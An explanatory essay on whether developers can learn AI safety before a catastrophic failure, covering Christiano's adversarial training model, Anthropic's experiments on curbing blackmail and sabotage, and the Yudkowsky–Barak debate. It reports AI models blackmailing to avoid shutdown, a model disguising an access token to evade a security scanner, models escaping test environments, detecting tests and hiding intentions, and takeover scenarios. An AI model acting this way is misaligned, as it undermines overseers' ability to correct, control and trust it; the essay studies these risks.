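In 2016, Christiano proposed a model, "learning with catastrophes", in which the disaster happens only in training. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript to an oracle, a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. The transcript can be entirely made up, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world.

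Once deployed, the agent can't consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. Christiano therefore measures a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward if none occurs.

The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. If a simulated server room burns down regardless of what the agent does, training on the transcript won't teach the agent anything about deleting files. The oracle therefore has to judge the decision as well as the outcome.

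With unlimited access to the oracle, the training would work as follows before each real episode:

1. Search every possible environment for one in which the current agent causes a catastrophe.
2. If the search finds one, add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and search again.
3. If the search finds none, let the agent begin the episode.

Each staged catastrophe brings a competent learner closer to a policy that avoids them all, so it will eventually find one. But the full search would take far too long. If the agent could observe any of ten things at each of 30 steps, there would be 10³⁰ sequences to try. Christiano suggests replacing the full search with an adversary, a second model that learns to create situations in which the agent fails. Redwood Research later used human and AI adversaries similarly, to look for injuries that its story filter missed.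 Christiano didn't think an adversary would be enough by itself.

Staged disasters can teach the right caution only if they resemble the real one closely enough for the lesson to carry over. For example, an adversary that only invents scenarios about accounting firms will never stage the loss of the developer's own computers.

The oracle must also recognize the disaster. In Christiano's game, the adversary earns +1 for a transcript that the oracle calls catastrophic and −1 for one that it doesn't. If the oracle fails to recognize a kind of disaster, the adversary is trained to stop staging it, and the agent is never penalized for it. Christiano accepts that a powerful AI system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. The oracle would then have to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained, so developers would already need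 capable AI helpers they can trust.

### Does caution carry over to new situations?

Some of the best evidence on transfer comes from the AI company Anthropic. In 2025, it published tests in which AI models faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model learned from emails that the employee planning to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the employee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such behavior in situations the training had not covered.

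Researchers measured how often Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate across the three kinds of test was 22%. They then trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%.

For the next set of examples, the researchers gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still avoided the bad act in every example, but it tended to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

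The researchers also tried examples in which the assistant faced no temptation itself, but a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. The assistant declines to pick a new limit and explains that the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests allowing immediate automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

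| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Assistant resists and gives reasons, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the tests. But it worked only when the answers were good. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

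Training on cases similar to a test can also make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those cases. A developer who looked only at the blackmail results might have thought Sonnet 4.5 was safer than it was. The model trained on advice did better than those trained on temptations in a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

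### Why might reasons help?

A set of correct actions is usually consistent with many rules. If the disk agent sees 10,000 examples of an agent leaving client folders alone, it could learn to protect anything that nobody can replace, or just to avoid folders with "client" in the name. Both rules fit every example, but they lead to different actions on the developer's own computers. An explanation that deletion would destroy the only copy favors the broader rule. Kovalenko and Redchych saw something like the narrower rule when their office agents learned to ask before irreversible actions and then made purchases in an unfamiliar shop without asking.

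Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they don't claim to fully understand why their methods work. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is encouraging because a description may be the only way for an agent to encounter an unprecedented catastrophe before it happens.

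### What the tests leave open

The harms in these experiments were fictional, and the experiments did not test the step from a lesser harm to a far greater one. The advice was also more closely related to the danger than it might seem, because the researchers started from a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. So although the format of the examples was new, someone had already identified the kind of harm.

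Most of the experiments trained the model to imitate demonstrations, so they provide only limited evidence about learning from penalties. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. They also used reinforcement learning on harmful requests in ordinary chats, and found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions made the model improve faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though it never needed the tools. So rewards for good behavior in a chat can carry over to an agent to some extent, although a reward for refusing a harmful request is different from a penalty for harm that has already happened.

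A 1% rate is also far too high for catastrophic actions, since an agent may face many temptations. Anthropic's later models scored 0% on these tests, but the researchers say their checks can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose a catastrophic action. According to Failure First's *Threat Horizon Q2 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models can often distinguish tests from real use. Even a perfect score could therefore partly reflect models behaving well because they detect a test.

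### Can developers learn by trial and error?

Anthropic's researchers found a better training method by trying worse ones on models that couldn't do catastrophic damage. People disagree about whether this trial and error can continue as AI systems become more powerful.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that trial and error can't work for dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors." People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars partly because these have happened many times. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, however, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but the people in charge had to decide before the test could settle the question,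 and if the worry had been correct, nobody would have survived to use the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguish the time before AI systems could kill everyone from the time after. Methods that developers can test only in the first period must work in the second.

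The supplement compares this to deciding whether to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making him the pretend dictator of a town wouldn't be a good test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. He might behave well for that reason alone. Similarly, an AI system that has no realistic chance of taking over may behave well because it has no better option.

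Developers could try to fool an AI system into believing that it had a chance to cause such a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for fake weapons differs from one that can build real weapons and understand them in detail. The systems may also change as they become more capable or design their own successors. Developers would therefore need a theory of how AI systems think, and the first real test of that theory would come when failure was no longer survivable.

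This is the resemblance condition from Christiano's model applied to the developers, who have to generalize from staged or smaller failures to one that nobody has seen.

### Is one critical attempt always dangerous?

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates the claim that some attempts allow no second try from the claim, often combined with it, that people can't learn enough beforehand to expect success. Drinking from a newly bought bottle of water allows no second try if the water is poisoned, since someone who dies can't learn from the mistake. But poisoned bottles are rare, so this isn't a good reason to stop drinking water.

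People sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, for which engineers practiced under less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The disagreement about AI therefore depends on how closely the available practice can resemble the real situation.

Yudkowsky agrees that early experiments are useful, but in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) he argues that they may not teach developers enough. NASA's Mars Observer, for example, launched in 1992 with the benefit of earlier missions, tests on Earth and a very good understanding of the relevant physics. NASA lost contact with the probe 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors slowly leaked into the same pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on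 Earth hadn't reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

In another of his examples, an error destroyed the means of correcting it. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to manage its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A developer who relies on retraining to fix a misaligned AI system faces a similar danger if the system can interfere with the retraining.

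These cases make it plausible that careful people can fail at something they can try only once, but they don't establish how often that happens. Yudkowsky chose failures to illustrate a difficulty, and successful missions would have made a different impression. How well people understand the system matters more to the comparison than the number of failures. NASA's engineers knew the physical laws that governed their probe, whereas nobody can yet explain in comparable detail how a large language model reaches its decisions.

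### The case for many attempts

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, makes one of the best arguments on the other side in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects capabilities to keep growing continuously, though exponentially, with different skills passing the human level at different times. Developers would see many smaller failures before any system could cause the worst one. They could study which alignment methods keep working as models improve. People would also have increasingly capable AI tools for defense and research. Clara Collier also argues in *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book in Asterisk, that continuous progress would give people more than one chance, even if it were fairly fast.

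OpenAI has changed its thinking in a similar way. It once saw the arrival of human-level AI as a single moment, and it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 out of caution. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company calls that level of caution disproportionate and says it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems.

Barak answers the story about Bob by imagining a long series of Bobs. The first works as an intern, later ones manage teams, and eventually one becomes the mayor of a real town, then the head of a province. If they all secretly wanted to seize power, each would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last promotion. Barak finds this very unlikely because models that still make mistakes at everything else would have to hide their intentions without ever failing. He also doubts that an early model would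 care only about taking over the world and be willing to wait for a later model to do it.

The intermediate systems could be especially informative. *Continuity Assumptions* gives the example of systems that have begun to deceive people but are still bad at it. Developers could catch them, find out what caused the deception and test ways to prevent it. A remedy that worked might also prevent a greater failure with the same cause.

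OpenAI's experience with its long-running model provides some evidence that lesser harms can teach caution about greater ones. In one case, a security scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the parts, and reassembled them when it needed the token. OpenAI linked such behavior to the persistence that made the model useful for long tasks. The same persistence could cause much greater harm in a more capable system, so an incident that does little damage can help people understand a dangerous one. When OpenAI added safeguards and replayed some of the earlier situations, it caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and what it missed was of low severity.

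### Would the warnings appear in time?

Yudkowsky replies to Barak that even gradual progress leads from failures people can study to a point where "failure kills the observer", and that developers must generalize from one to the other no matter how many small steps separate them.

In the 2026 essay, he compares this to the German invasion of France in 1940. The German divisions arrived one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its border defenses after the first arrived and before the next did. Gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows, which Christiano's low-stakes setting also requires. However, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded.

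Failures could also stop being visible long before they become catastrophic. A participant in the discussion of Barak's review describes a capability level at which models can reliably hide their intentions and a much higher one at which they could take over. Developers would then be able to study only models below the lower level, which might differ in important ways from those above it.

Barak roughly estimates that the length of the tasks AI can do quadruples each year. At that rate, if models could hide their intentions once they could do week-long tasks, and could take over once they could do tasks 64 times as long, the gap would last three years. During those years, successive deceptive models would look the same as trustworthy ones in ordinary use. These thresholds are invented, and nobody knows whether the real ones are far apart. If models become dangerous before they can hide their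 intentions well, the warnings will come in time.

Anthropic's published plan, called Bumpers, is based on the more hopeful assumption that if an early human-level AI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs. Anthropic acknowledges that ordinary attempts to align such a system might fail, so the plan depends on detection working. A model's deception matters less if developers can detect it from the model's internal activity.

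Developers also have to notice warnings and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. Industries such as aviation collect reports of near misses so that other companies can learn from them. AI companies have less reason to publicize incidents that stay inside their own systems than those that harm outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), warns that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg."

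Correcting each visible failure could also make later warnings harder to see. In a mild example, training nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail on the test, but not comparable misbehavior elsewhere. If developers keep changing a model until it passes, a good result may mean they fixed the cause, or only that the remaining problems don't appear in the test.

### What evidence could change people's minds?

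The dispute is largely about how well lessons from one generation of AI systems transfer to the next. Pointing out that some lessons transfer, or that the final conditions will be different, doesn't settle this. A more informative approach would be to develop a training method on weaker models, apply it unchanged to stronger ones, and compare their failures in situations that neither had trained on. Barak's view would look stronger if failures stayed rare or grew predictably over many generations. There would be more reason to fear the last step if a method that had worked repeatedly suddenly stopped working.

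Such experiments would still not test a model that can actually take over. Kutasov and colleagues applied their techniques to every new production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the view that alignment has so far been "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman.

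Barak asked what evidence from current models would make his critics more hopeful. One participant wanted models to have near-zero failure rates on tasks they already understand, and never to delete whole codebases, before developers moved on to more capable systems. This is a reasonable test of present methods, since a method that can't reliably prevent familiar harms is unlikely to prevent unfamiliar ones. But passing it might not persuade everyone, because a model that behaves well only until it can take over would also have near-zero failure rates.

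### Keeping the worst error survivable

Developers can also try to avoid putting an AI system in a position where one error could not be undone. For the developer whose agent manages its computers, this could be as simple as keeping a current backup on a disconnected drive. If the agent wiped the computers, the developer could restore them, find the decision that caused the loss and train the agent against it.

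On a larger scale, Carlsmith similarly argues that no single AI system should ever be able to take over the world, even if it tried. That could require spreading power widely and continually improving defenses. But defending against one very capable AI system may require others, for example to protect computer networks or monitor its work. Those systems might then be able to take over if they cooperated. Preventing them from communicating secretly could help, though Carlsmith expects this to become difficult with systems far more capable than people.

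AI agents could also fail together without cooperating, perhaps because a war or natural disaster gave many of them an opportunity at once. If one agent escapes human control six months before another, people may be able to stop the first and correct the second, but if the gap is only a few days, they may not have time to apply what they learned from the first failure.
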